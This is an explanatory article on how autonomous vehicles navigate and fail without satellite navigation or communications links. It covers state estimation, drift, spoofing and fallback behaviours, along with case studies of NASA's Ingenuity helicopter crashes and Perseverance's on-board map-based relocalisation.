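# On-board AI without a network: how it fails and how it is tested when satellite navigation and communications are lost

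## What a machine must do for itself when it is cut off

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on a device's own computer and needs no remote server to produce its output. The device may be a phone, a camera, a Mars rover, a submarine beneath an ice shelf, a delivery drone or a driverless taxi. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of security research, uses the term "edge inference" for running a trained model on the device. Engineers usually train the model on much larger computers, then load it onto the device.

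A vehicle that runs all of its software on board can still depend heavily on outside signals. Most outdoor vehicles get their position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS, which also supplies accurate time. Because a GNSS receiver only picks up a broadcast, a vehicle can lose the satellite signal while its radio link to base still works, or the reverse.

The two-way link carries everything else. It delivers new maps and the results of computations too demanding to run on board. It also lets a person give remote assistance, which means advice or confirmation for a vehicle that drives itself. Engineers use the link to watch for faults, send software updates, and collect results from new software in shadow mode, where it runs on real inputs but controls nothing. A remotely supervised vehicle is in a state called lost link when its communication with its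 operator has failed.

Underwater vehicles have no GNSS when submerged, and they usually communicate by acoustic modem, which is slow, delayed and noisy. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a submerged vehicle has to plan and steer with its own limited computer. *Navigating Without GPS*, a Belfer Center policy paper on military drones, points out that a more autonomous aircraft depends less on its communications link but more on its navigation, since no pilot is there to notice that it has gone off course.

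The "AI" in these vehicles is typically a mix of neural networks and hand-written software. A network trained on labelled images detects objects, while hand-written software works out where the vehicle is and turns a planned path into motor commands. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models for robots, describes a fast-flying drone that uses a network to predict collision-free paths directly from noisy observations and a separate estimator to track its own motion. Learned and hand-written parts can also be combined in a single component. *LBDU-VIO* (Guo, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts a small neural network inside a conventional navigation filter to predict how the motion sensors' errors change. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a learned detector tends to fail on scenes unlike its training data, whereas a hand-written filter fails when an assumption about the sensors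 is false.

### Prediction and correction

Almost every case centres on the state estimator, software that combines sensor readings into one estimate of position, speed and attitude (which way the vehicle points and tilts). Its basic input comes from an inertial measurement unit, which contains gyroscopes that measure rotation and accelerometers that measure acceleration. These sensors need no outside signal, so jamming does not affect them.

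*Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, a page from the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, describes the cycle in an early version of the autopilot's filter, on which later versions build. The software adds up the rotation readings to get the vehicle's attitude. It uses the attitude to convert the accelerations into north, east and down, and removes gravity. It then adds up the accelerations to get velocity, and the velocities to get position. It repeats this prediction with every new reading from the motion sensors, and each time the filter increases its estimate of how wrong the prediction may be.

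Then a measurement arrives from another sensor, perhaps a satellite fix. The filter takes the difference between the measured and the predicted position, which engineers call the innovation, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. How far depends on the two uncertainties. In one dimension, with *P* for the variance of the prediction and *R* for the variance of the measurement, the rule is:

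K = P / (P + R)

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 4 m and the satellite fix has one of 2 m. Then *P* is 16, *R* is 4 and *K* is 0.8. If the fix lies 5 m east of the prediction, the estimate moves 4 m east. The variance falls to (1 − K) × P, or 3.2, so the new standard deviation is about 1.8 m, slightly better than either source alone.

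A real filter does this with many quantities at once. The main filter in PX4, another open-source drone autopilot, tracks 24 numbers, including the wind and the constant errors, or biases, of the drone's gyroscopes and accelerometers. Errors in these quantities are correlated in predictable ways, so a satellite fix can also correct the estimated speed, the tilt and the gyroscope bias. Cameras can replace satellites as the source of corrections, but the filter needs some source. According to ArduPilot's page, an unaided prediction from the cheap sensors of small drones stays useful for a few seconds.

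### How the error grows

Drift is the position error that builds up when a vehicle estimates its movement with no outside reference. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant *a*, the velocity error after *t* seconds is *at* and the position error is ½*at*². The position error therefore grows with the square of time. With an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position is wrong by 18 m after one minute and by 1,800 m after ten.

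Gyroscope drift can cause the same kind of error even when the accelerometer is working correctly. *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a course text from the US Air Force Academy, calls this less direct route more dangerous. If the gyroscopes have drifted, the software has a slightly wrong estimate of which way is down, so it subtracts gravity in the wrong direction and computes a horizontal acceleration that does not exist. A tilt error of only 0.06 degrees produces the 0.01 m/s² above. Over long periods the simple formula breaks down, because the false movement feeds back into the computed direction of gravity and the error oscillates with a period of about 84 minutes. At ten minutes, this effect reduces the 1,800 m figure by only about 5%.

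Cameras greatly slow the growth of position error. Odometry means estimating movement step by step from cameras, laser scanners, wheels or motion sensors. A camera-based system picks out distinctive points in one image, finds them again in the next, and works out how the camera must have moved. When combined with motion sensors, this is called visual-inertial odometry. Its error grows roughly with distance travelled rather than with the square of time. With a 2% error, a vehicle's estimated position is off by 20 m after a kilometre and 200 m after ten. Better equipment lowers the percentage but does not eliminate drift. *Odyssey* (2025), a dataset for testing car navigation, includes stretches without satellite signals that averaged 450 m, over which its high-grade reference system drifted by 0.067%, or about 30 cm.

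To test what happens when the camera stops, Guo and colleagues removed one to ten seconds of images from five recorded indoor drone sequences, so that position had to be estimated from the motion sensors alone. The best competing method's average error rose from 5.2 cm per metre of path with a one-second gap to 18.7 cm with a ten-second gap. The version with the learned sensor model did better, but its error also roughly tripled, from 4.4 cm to 14.0 cm. These averages cover the whole recording, including long stretches with a working camera, so the error within the gap itself was larger.

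Better odometry can't solve the problem outright, because each step compares the present view only with the one just before. If the estimate is already 20 m too far east, the next pair of images will look the same as if the estimate were correct, so the machine can't detect the error from them. Any new error adds to the old. Amiri (2026) notes in *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture*, a simulation study of a drone without satellite navigation, that a consistent track does not show that the absolute position is right or that the aircraft has reached its destination.

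Relocalisation removes drift by matching sensor data to a stored map. After a good match, the error depends on the quality of the map and the match, not on how far the vehicle has travelled. If a vehicle drifts by 2% of the distance it travels and gets a fix accurate to 3 m every 500 m, its error just before each fix is at most about 13 m, even after 50 km. With odometry alone, its error after 50 km would be a kilometre. Mission planners for NASA's Perseverance rover have had to deal with this kind of accumulated error on Mars.

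The vehicle can make the map itself. *RootSLAM* (2026) presents software for building a map and finding one's place in it at the same time. Its tests include recordings that begin in a room, pass through open spaces and return to the room. Odometry drifted by tens of metres in all four systems compared. Recognising the first room again removed most of this drift, but not every system could do so, because the views on leaving and returning overlapped so little. A vehicle on a one-way journey cannot correct its drift this way.

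The machine then needs a map made by someone else, and no kind of map works everywhere. According to the Belfer Center paper, matching camera images fails under cloud and when the light or season changes, matching the shape of the terrain works badly over flat ground, and matching magnetic readings needs a detailed worldwide map that is not yet public. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SASGeo*, try to avoid the problem of seasonal change by matching the layout of roads, buildings and waterways instead of their appearance. In 220 synthetic trials, their best methods ranked the right place first about 95% of the time, against 58.6% for a cruder summary of the same features. They have not tested it in flight. The remaining 5% matters because a confident match to the wrong place does more harm than no match.

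### Missing, false, late, or nothing to measure

The phrases "lost GPS" and "lost its sensors" can describe at least four different conditions in a vehicle, and a defence against one may be useless or harmful against another.

A signal can be missing because the vehicle is in a tunnel or under ice, or because someone is jamming it (drowning out a navigation or communication signal with radio noise). This is the easiest condition to detect, because the data stop. The PX4 autopilot stops using a satellite receiver that has sent no data for two seconds. The estimator can then increase its stated uncertainty and continue by prediction for a limited time.

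Spoofing is the sending of a false navigation signal that a receiver accepts as real. A broken sensor can have a similar effect, and in both cases the data keep arriving and may look excellent. Estimators reject a measurement if its difference from the predicted value, called the innovation, is too large, for instance more than three standard deviations. But a false position close enough to the prediction passes this check, and after a long gap a true position may fail it because the prediction has drifted. Designers must therefore choose when to reset the estimate to the satellite position, and PX4 offers two settings for this. The default is meant for cases where GNSS is generally reliable, and resets the estimate if no other source of position is in use. The alternative is meant for cases where GNSS may be lost permanently, and avoids such resets while another sensor still supplies position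 or speed. The default suits a drone coming out of a tunnel but is a poor choice for one that is receiving false signals.

Sensor data can be accurate but late. *FoMo* (2026), a dataset recorded by a robot in the Forêt Montmorency, reports an average delay of 51 milliseconds between the camera's shutter and the time stamp on the image, with a standard deviation of about 9 milliseconds. In that average delay, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s covers half a metre. If it is also turning at 100 degrees a second, it rotates 5 degrees, which shifts the apparent position of an object 20 m away by nearly 2 m. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends applying each measurement at the time the sensor took it, not the time it arrived. PX4 does this by storing readings in a buffer, running its filter slightly in the past to fuse them in the right order, and projecting the result forward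 to the present. This corrects a known, steady delay, but it does little about variation in the delay and nothing about a remote operator's advice that arrives too late to use.

Losing outside time does less damage when a machine's sensors share one clock. *RoboCap* (2026) describes a wearable recording device whose clock can drift by up to about 6.5 milliseconds an hour. Because all of its sensors use that clock, they stay synchronized with one another and drift only relative to outside time.

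Even a working sensor may find nothing useful to measure. A camera facing a blank wall delivers sharp images with no distinctive points, and one facing a row of identical pillars delivers points that the software cannot tell apart. *Not Losing Your Way* (D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in drones that inspect tunnels and tanks. The software computes how tightly the camera data constrain the drone's position in each direction. In a featureless place, this measure drops sharply in one or more directions. The drone then creates its own landmarks by dropping small markers on the floor or dabbing the wall with a wet sponge. In corridor tests, this reduced the position error by about 35%. However, each configuration was tested only five times, and an external motion-capture system controlled the flight, so the drone did not yet rely on the improved estimate to fly safely.

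The remedy is strange but soundly reasoned, since a cleverer algorithm could not have found an answer that the images did not contain. *Physical AI* likewise notes that neither hand-written nor learned estimators can recover information that the sensors never captured. A different kind of sensor may help if it responds to something present in the environment. Engineers state in advance the places, weather and signals for which they designed and tested a system, but they can easily forget to include the texture of the ground.

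### What fits on board

A vehicle has a fixed computer, so it can't add machines to handle a harder problem as a data centre can. The computer also draws on the same battery as the motors. *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors* (2026) compares chips at the small end of the range, some of which run on less than 200 milliwatts, and stresses that such devices often have to work without dedicated cooling.

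A processor can slow down as it heats up, so neither its rated speed nor a short test on a cool bench is a good guide to its speed in use. *Transferable Latency Prediction for Fast LLM Screening on Heterogeneous Edge Devices* (2026), a paper on language models on small devices, cites earlier work on phones in which heavy use of the thermal budget substantially lowered sustained performance. In a vehicle, a camera that takes 20 images a second leaves the processor 50 milliseconds for each. If a hot processor needs 60, the software has to skip images or fall steadily further behind.

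Memory and computing speed also limit how much checking a vehicle can do. PX4 can run several copies of its estimator side by side, each with a different combination of sensors, and switch to whichever is most consistent. This protects against a sensor that gives bad data, whereas a single copy mainly protects against a sensor that stops giving data. The design allows up to 16 copies, and the developers have demonstrated four on one common flight processor.

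The same limits apply to relocalisation. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes the drone that won an international contest in autonomous flight. Its designers faced a problem because learned methods of matching images to maps were accurate but needed too much computation to run in real time on a small aircraft, while odometry needed less but drifted too much. Designers can look for a method that needs less computation, or shrink a model until it fits, as happened with the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

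### Fallback behaviours

A fallback behaviour is what a system is programmed to do when it cannot continue normally. A runtime monitor may trigger it. This is a simple, trusted program that watches a complex one during operation and overrides it when needed. Cars usually slow down and stop. A submarine can surface unless it is under ice. Aircraft have the widest choice, and PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* gives a typical set. The table lists the main behaviours and the position information each one needs.

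| Behaviour | What the aircraft does | Position information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings | A valid position estimate |
| Return | Flies back to its home point | Its position on the globe, and that of home |
| Land | Comes down under control where it is | A local estimate, relative to any starting point |
| Descend | Comes down without holding its place | None |
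| Disarm | Stops the motors at once | None |
| Flight termination | Switches off all controllers and sets outputs to preset values, which may open a parachute | None |

By default, the aircraft responds to most failures by first holding for a set number of seconds, so that a person can step in or a brief interruption can pass. If two failures call for different responses, the aircraft carries out the more severe one. For example, if losing the hand controller calls for Return and losing the ground station calls for Land, the aircraft lands when both are lost.

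Return is a sensible response to a lost link as long as the aircraft still has its position, but it is unavailable if jamming has taken out both. A drone flying autonomously that loses its position tries Return, then Land, then Descend, and each successive step leaves it less control over where it touches the ground.

Losing a valid position can also disable a seemingly unrelated safeguard. The PX4 autopilot can turn a drone for home when the remaining battery time falls to the time needed for the trip. It needs a valid position to calculate the trip time, so without one this protection never triggers. There is no warning that it is off, and only the battery-level thresholds remain. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

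## Ingenuity: a Mars helicopter over ground with nothing to track

Ingenuity was a 1.8 kg helicopter that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built to test whether an aircraft could fly in the thin air of Mars. It arrived in February 2021 attached to the underside of the Perseverance rover, and that April it made the first powered, controlled flight on another planet. NASA planned up to five test flights in 30 days. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter flew 72 times in almost three years, until a hard landing broke its rotor blades. Its camera worked throughout, but on Flight 6 the images had the wrong timestamps, and on Flight 72 they showed almost nothing the navigation software could use.

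Ingenuity could not be steered from Earth because signals took minutes to arrive. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) gives a communication delay of 5 minutes or more, and *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters* (Delaune, 2021) gives about 15 minutes one way when Mars is 180 million miles away. The designers planned for 90-second flights, so a flight would be over before its first data reached Earth. A helicopter also tips over without constant correction, and Ingenuity's control system made corrections 500 times a second.

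Mars has no satellite navigation, and its magnetic field is too weak for a compass. Before each flight, people on Earth checked the expected weather and sent a list of waypoints. From take-off to landing, the helicopter navigated using only its own sensors. For each waypoint, it adjusted its height, turned, flew straight to the point, turned again and paused. The rover relayed the flight data to Earth.

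### How it measured its own movement

*Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, by Grip, Lam and colleagues, describes the nearly finished design. Ingenuity carried gyroscopes and accelerometers, a laser rangefinder that measured height, and a black-and-white camera pointing straight down. These parts were cheap and had been developed mostly for phones and small drones. A Kalman filter, the kind of predict-and-correct estimator explained in the previous section, combined their readings and tracked 21 numbers.

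Between images, the filter estimated movement by adding up the readings of the motion sensors. For most of the flight a new image arrived 30 times a second, and Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, explains in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* what happened next:

1. The software read the image's time stamp to find out when the camera had taken it.
2. It predicted where surface features from earlier images, such as rocks and sand ripples, should appear at that moment.
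3. It found where they actually appeared.
4. It used the difference to correct the estimates of position, velocity and attitude.

Suppose the helicopter is 5 m up and moving at 2.2 m/s, but the filter's estimate is 2 m/s. In a third of a second, a stone directly below falls behind by 73 cm instead of the predicted 67 cm. With Delaune's pixel size, the stone appears almost 4 pixels from the predicted spot, so the filter raises its speed estimate.

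To find such features, the software looked for small, corner-like spots with strong contrast. It divided the image into nine tiles and kept up to 28 spots in each, then followed them through later images by matching the pattern of brightness around them. It discarded any spots whose movement did not fit the rest. About three times a second, it started again with a new reference image. Engineers wrote all these rules by hand, and the process used no neural network.

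This method is a form of odometry, so errors in horizontal position and heading built up during a flight. The rangefinder limited the height error. Shortly before touchdown the helicopter stored one image, which people on Earth later compared with the known terrain to work out where it had landed.

A camera measures angles, so the filter also needed the distance to each feature. The designers assumed that all the features lay on a flat plane of known slope. From a height of 5 m, a stone on a half-metre rise is only 4.5 m away and crosses the view 11% faster than a stone on the plane, so a speed estimate based on that stone would be 11% too high. Grip and colleagues therefore planned to fly only over fairly flat ground, where heights varied by about 10% of the flight height, or half a metre at the planned 5 m. The software also needed texture to track, so the intended ground was what JPL describes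 as flat but pebbly.

Grip and colleagues name long-term drift and sensitivity to rough terrain as the method's two main disadvantages, which they considered acceptable for a technology demonstration. In return, they got a filter that needed little computing, worked while the helicopter hovered, and could use images as soon as they arrived.

No test site on Earth could combine Mars's thin air with realistic ground and room to fly, so the team tested the parts separately. In a large vacuum chamber at JPL, a tether carried part of the helicopter's weight, and the team kept planned sideways movement within half a metre of the centre. Outdoors, they mounted the sensors and computers on a commercial drone and compared the results with precise satellite positioning. They also simulated 247 complete flights, varying the wind, the shape and texture of the ground, and the delays in the computers.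 All the simulated landings were well within the limits, which included a sideways speed of no more than 0.5 m/s. The simulated terrain was rougher than the team expected to meet, but they were planning for a few flights over a site that people had inspected in advance.

Ingenuity's only real fallback was to land where it was. It could not wait in the air for advice, because its battery lasted minutes at most and it was unstable without active control. If the navigation computer missed 50 messages in a row, or a tenth of a second's worth, another computer took over with a simpler estimate from the motion sensors and rangefinder and tried to land within a few seconds.

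### Flight 6: good images with the wrong times

Ingenuity's sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, was the first after the planned five. The helicopter was to climb to 10 m, fly 150 m southwest at 4 m/s, take pictures along a short southward leg, and land about 50 m to the northeast. The height and speed were twice the normal values in the original design.

About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in the image stream caused one image to be lost. The loss itself was harmless, but every later image arrived with an inaccurate time stamp, so the filter compared each image with the view expected at a different moment.

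Suppose the image timestamps are wrong by one frame, or 33 milliseconds. In steady, level flight this does little harm, because each image and the reference image are wrong by the same amount. But if the helicopter is tilting at 20 degrees a second, the filter's value for the camera's direction is off by two-thirds of a degree. At a height of 10 m, that shifts the view by about 12 cm on the ground. The filter treats part of the shift as movement that never happened. The control system then tilts the helicopter to cancel this false movement, and that tilt produces the next error, which is why the helicopter swung back and forth.

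The helicopter rolled and pitched by more than 20 degrees, and its power use spiked. Its software compensated for ordinary delays between the two computers, much as the PX4 autopilot does, but that could not help because the recorded image times were wrong. The automatic landing did not trigger either, since images and estimates kept arriving.

Ingenuity still finished its route and landed within about 5 m of the intended spot. Grip gives two main reasons. The designers had left a wide stability margin, so the control system could tolerate large errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed the filter to stop using the camera at the end of the descent. In the design that Grip and colleagues describe, the cutoff came about 1 m above the ground, partly as a precaution against dust and partly because a sudden correction could make the software register a touchdown too early. At a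 descent speed of 1 m/s, the helicopter relied on its motion sensors alone for about a second, which is too short for much drift.

Without the false corrections, the helicopter stopped swinging and levelled out. Its landing gear could tolerate a tilt of up to 15 degrees at touchdown, and it had been tilting further than that a few seconds earlier. The rule that protected it was meant to deal with dust and false touchdowns, and nobody had foreseen the timing fault.

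The bad time stamps mainly threatened the helicopter's stability and had little effect on position. Delaune's later reconstruction gives a position error of 6 m, or 2.8% of the distance flown, which is not unusual compared with the flights that followed.

For the next two flights, the team left the helicopter's separate colour camera off as a precaution against a repeat. The team also changed the flight software to reduce the effect of lost images. JPL's *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023) reports that the fix worked for the next 46 flights. (It also mentions several lost images on Flight 6, while Grip's account mentions one.) On Flight 53, in July 2023, the camera system dropped more images than the new software allowed for. A program called LAND_NOW, on board since the first flight to handle a few dozen kinds of problems, landed the helicopter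 74 seconds into a scouting flight planned to last 136. The helicopter flew again twelve days later.

### Flight 72: a sharp view of bare sand

Engineers had known for years that some Martian ground can make visual navigation fail. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes parts of the plain explored by the rover Opportunity with almost no visual texture near the rover. It also cites a failure of visual odometry on the mission's 235th Martian day, because the camera's view held too few useful features. A rover can stop and point its camera somewhere else when this happens, but Ingenuity's camera was fixed and the helicopter could stop only by landing.

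The helicopter had already flown over such ground in December 2021, when Flight 18 ended on sand so free of rocks that the software warned of a lack of features. The team had picked the site because rocks would have made landing dangerous, but the navigation system needed them for tracking. The team then planned to adjust the fault settings to make a premature landing less likely on the next flight.

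Two years later Ingenuity reached a much larger area of sand. NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* shows the widest stretch of nearly featureless ground it had crossed, photographed from 12 m up on 22 December 2023. SpaceNews reported that, at a briefing a year later, chief engineer Travis Brown said the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though still within the range of earlier flights. On Flight 71, in early January 2024, trouble with visual navigation triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter was moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s when it touched down, five times the design limit. It bounced and ploughed through the sand, but the team saw no damage.

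Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and find out where it was. The table separates the recorded flight data from what the investigators inferred afterwards.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 s | The helicopter climbs to 12 m, hovers and takes pictures | Flight data |
| 19 s | It begins its descent | Flight data |
| About 20 s | The software cannot find enough features to track | Flight data |
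| By 32 s | The helicopter is on the ground and its radio is silent | Flight data |
| At touchdown | It is moving sideways at high speed | Marks in the sand, in later photographs |
| At or just after touchdown | It hits the slope of a sand ripple, then pitches and rolls sharply; all four blades snap about a third of the way from the tip | Photographs of the blades and structural analysis |
| Moments later | Vibration tears off the rest of one blade, and a surge in power demand cuts the radio | Most likely explanation |

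The descent lasted about 12 seconds, long enough for a small attitude error to do harm. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so if the attitude estimate is wrong by 0.65 degrees, a helicopter that is level according to its software accelerates sideways at about 0.04 m/s². After 12 seconds it is moving at 0.5 m/s, the landing limit. Normally the camera would reveal this movement within a fraction of a second. The rangefinder could not replace the camera because it measured height, not sideways speed.

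Neither of the safeguards that had saved Flight 6 could help. The stability margin keeps a helicopter from swinging out of control, but even a perfectly stable controller will hold the wrong speed if the speed estimate is wrong. Ignoring the camera in the last metre prevents false corrections, but it does not remove a speed error that has already built up. The fallback behaviour could not help either, because landing safely required a good estimate of sideways speed. On Flight 71 the software had detected the problem and responded as programmed, but the helicopter still landed at five times the limit.

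The two faults also needed different repairs. The Flight 6 images contained all the information the filter needed, so a software change could make the next lost image much less dangerous. The Flight 72 images lacked that information, as a drone's images do when its camera faces a blank wall, so reliable navigation would have needed another kind of sensor or a different route.

Grip described this account as the most likely of several scenarios that fit the data. He said the root cause was degraded navigation over "visually bland terrain, possibly in combination with high local slopes". The last second or so is the least certain part of the reconstruction, because fatigue or unseen damage from the rough landing on Flight 71 could have made the blades break just before touchdown instead of just after. In January 2024, project manager Teddy Tzanetos thought that the blades had struck the ground,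 according to Live Science's *Ingenuity helicopter's final images reveal fatal rotor damage*. The investigators later rejected this explanation because all four blades had broken at a similar, structurally weak point, which suggested that bending loads had snapped them.

In December 2024 JPL promised a full NASA technical report within a few weeks. Flaherty, in *NASA report on Ingenuity rotorcraft’s failure on Mars*, wrote that NASA had published it, but the article's findings are those in JPL's press release. Two years on, the report does not seem to be readily available. The public explanation therefore comes from that release, some captioned images and the briefing. JPL's summary omits Flight 72's touchdown speed and the number of features the software was tracking, so outsiders cannot check how quickly the estimate went wrong or how close earlier flights had come to the same failure.

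### Sixty-seven flights beyond the plan

Ingenuity flew beyond the conditions it was designed for long before it reached the sand. By December 2021 it had made 16 flights, reaching a height of 12 m (designed for 5 m), a distance of 625 m (designed for 300 m) and a duration of 170 seconds (designed for 90). It later reached a height of 24 m and a speed of 10 m/s.

Delaune reports a position error of 0.3% to 2.1% of the distance flown on the three planned flights that covered 100 m or more, and 0.3% to 6.2% on the next eight flights. The worst was Flight 9, which crossed an ancient lake bed with sharp slopes and ended with an error of 38.5 m after 625 m. Most of that error was sideways to the direction of travel, because the heading estimate had drifted. In *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover*, Verma, Nash and colleagues later put the error at up to 13% of the distance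 in complex terrain, or 39 m on a 300 m flight.

These position errors are a poor guide to the risk of a crash. People on Earth worked out the helicopter's true position after each flight, so the error did not carry over to the next one. An error in velocity is much more dangerous, and Delaune reports that the velocity estimates stayed accurate even on the flights with large drift. The team therefore had good reason to think that the aircraft was flying safely even when the position error tripled. Sloping ground mostly caused errors in position, but bare sand caused errors in velocity as well, so successful flights over slopes were weak evidence that the helicopter could fly safely over sand.

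For the mission as a whole, there is a strong case that the loss was a risk NASA had accepted rather than a failure. Scientific American reports that after the five scheduled flights, NASA decided to fly the helicopter for as long as it lasted. It carried no people and had already done its job. Keeping it on the ground would have protected the hardware but given up the scouting pictures and flight data that were the reason for continuing to fly it. JPL's assessment is that the tracking system was more than sufficient for the first five flights, which is all its designers had promised.

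The decision to fly again after Flight 71 is harder to judge. The helicopter had just landed at five times its sideways speed limit, for a reason that still applied, and it was standing on the same sand. But it could only leave the sand by flying, and a vertical hop was about the least demanding flight available. The choice was between a risky flight and the end of the mission. The decision would be much harder to defend for an aircraft flying over people, because the flight would put others at risk and the operator could send someone to fetch the aircraft instead.

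The investigators recommended navigation that copes better with featureless ground, and more robust handling of flight data when something goes wrong. Researchers had begun work on the flat-ground assumption well before the crash. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) notes that, over uneven ground, Ingenuity's method needs an accurate horizontal position to work out how far away each feature is. Delaune had already presented an alternative in 2021 that joins neighbouring features into small triangles. It assumes only that the triangle under the rangefinder's beam is flat, so the ground as a whole can have any shape. The method still has to find features in the image, so it would not by itself solve the problem of bare sand. NASA plans to launch three more helicopters to Mars in 2028 on the SkyFall mission. The processor aboard Perseverance that handled Ingenuity's radio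 link now helps the rover find its own position.

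## Perseverance: a rover that learned to find its own position

Perseverance, like Ingenuity, depended on people on Earth to work out its position, and waiting for them had become one of the main limits on how far it could drive by itself. In February 2026 the rover began working out its position on board, by relocalisation against a map made from orbit. The matching method was ready by 2023. Much of the later delay came from a phone processor with failing memory, because the team had to decide how closely two answers must agree before the rover acts on them.

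Perseverance tracks its movement by visual odometry and steers around obstacles with a self-driving system called AutoNav. Verma and colleagues write that odometry could in principle keep drift to about 2% of the distance driven, but engineers set the rover's software to assume 5% because a small heading error can cause a larger position error over a long drive. Where visual odometry fails, the software adds 50% of the distance driven to its uncertainty. In February 2023 the rover drove 655.8 m over three Martian days on one set of instructions, and its assumed uncertainty reached 32.92 m, about 5% of the distance.

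Visual odometry rarely fails, but its failures come in clusters. In *Roving on the Edge*, Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of 99.83% over the mission. Yet 34 failures, or 42% of all those up to December 2025, occurred on one 75 m stretch of bland ground that the rover crossed in late 2024. Two drives there ended early. For the next drive, planners switched off the usual protection and required odometry to succeed only once every 20 m, because the rover can free itself even if its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. Driving 20 m without odometry adds 10 m to the uncertainty in the rover's position, as much as 200 m of normal driving does.

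The people who plan the drives mark dangerous areas on the orbital map as "keep out" zones, and the rover's software enlarges each zone on every side by the current uncertainty in the rover's position. A gap between two hazards therefore closes when the uncertainty reaches half the gap's width. In March 2022, on the third day of a drive, the uncertainty had grown to almost 27 m, enough to close any gap narrower than 54 m. The rover drove 14 m and stopped because its software could find no path. After people on Earth worked out its position and reset the uncertainty to zero, it drove 245 m the next day.

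For such a reset, the rover sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it by hand to images from orbit. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the whole process took a day or more. Vandi Verma, the mission's chief engineer for robotic operations, summed up the reply as “You’re not lost, you’re safe. Keep going.” Because a Martian day is slightly longer than an Earth day, there are also periods of up to two weeks when each day's data arrive too late for the next day's plan. In April 2022 the rover stood still on two days out of eight because a panorama taken after another drive could not have reached Earth in time. The delay had mattered much less for earlier rovers, which covered only tens of metres a day on their own.

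If JPL had assumed 2% drift instead of 5%, the rover could have driven two and a half times as far before its position uncertainty reached the same size. But the uncertainty would still have grown without limit, and if the actual drift had exceeded 2%, the rover could have come closer to a hazard than its software allowed for.

### Matching the ground to a map from orbit

*Censible* (Nash, Dwight and colleagues, 2024) describes the matching method, which engineers wrote by hand. Nash and colleagues considered neural networks a promising but awkward alternative for a rover, because they need a lot of training data, much of it simulated, and a large network is hard to send to Mars and run there.

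The map comes from HiRISE, a camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter that resolves about 25 cm per pixel. Before the match, the rover finds its heading from the position of the Sun, so the software only has to search for a shift north–south and east–west. It then works through these steps:

1. The rover takes a panorama, usually five pairs of images from its two navigation cameras.
2. The software evens out differences in exposure and the darkening towards the edges of each image.
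3. It compares the two images in each pair to work out the distance to each point on the ground.
4. It uses the points between 3 m and 40 m away to draw the surroundings as seen from above, on the same 25 cm grid as the map.
5. It lays this overhead view on the map at every possible position within the search area and scores each fit.

Brightness values are a poor basis for scoring because the images come from two very different cameras, one on a mast and one in orbit, working under different amounts of dust. The software therefore uses a *census transform*, which compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 0 if the pixel is brighter than the neighbour and 1 if it is not. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours, in order, have 120, 110, 95, 90, 85, 98, 104 and 115, its code is 11000011. If haze halves all nine values and adds 40 to each, the code stays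 the same because the order from dark to bright has not changed.

To score a position, the software counts the digits that differ between the overhead view and the map across the whole view, ignoring places the cameras couldn't see, such as the ground behind a rock. A comparison of terrain heights contributes a smaller part of the score. A search radius of 30 m gives 240 × 240, or 57,600, positions to try, and the software picks the one with the lowest score. It then fits a curved surface to the scores around that position, which gives a position finer than one pixel. The steepness of the surface also measures confidence, since a steep dip means that the neighbouring positions fit much worse.

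Perseverance uses images differently from Ingenuity. The helicopter's software needed distinct spots that it could find again a fraction of a second later. The rover's software compares the pattern of an area up to 80 m across, so many faint differences can add up to a clear result even where no single stone stands out. The ground must still have a pattern large enough to show from orbit.

Nash and Dwight's team tested the method on all 264 panoramas available from the first two and a half years of the mission. They compared its answers with positions that specialists had found by hand. The average difference was 0.36 m, 99% of the answers lay within 0.93 m, and the largest difference was 1.07 m. The mission counts an error above 5 m as a failure, so the method had no failures. The table shows how the result changed when the team altered one thing at a time or used a standard alternative.

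| Version tested | Average error | Errors above 5 m, out of 264 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.36 m | 0 |
| Without the terrain heights | 0.36 m | 0 |
| Map at 50 cm per pixel | 0.48 m | 0 |
| One pair of images instead of five | 0.88 m | 6 |
| Without the census transform | 14.17 m | 185 |
| Mutual information, an older way of comparing images | 24.33 m | 216 |
| Normalised cross-correlation, another older way | 24.97 m | 225 |

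So the census transform accounts for almost all of the success. The software's positions differ from the specialists' by an average of 0.36 m, but its accuracy isn't known to the centimetre, because the specialists' own positions are good only to about half a metre. The software therefore agrees with people about as closely as anyone could measure.

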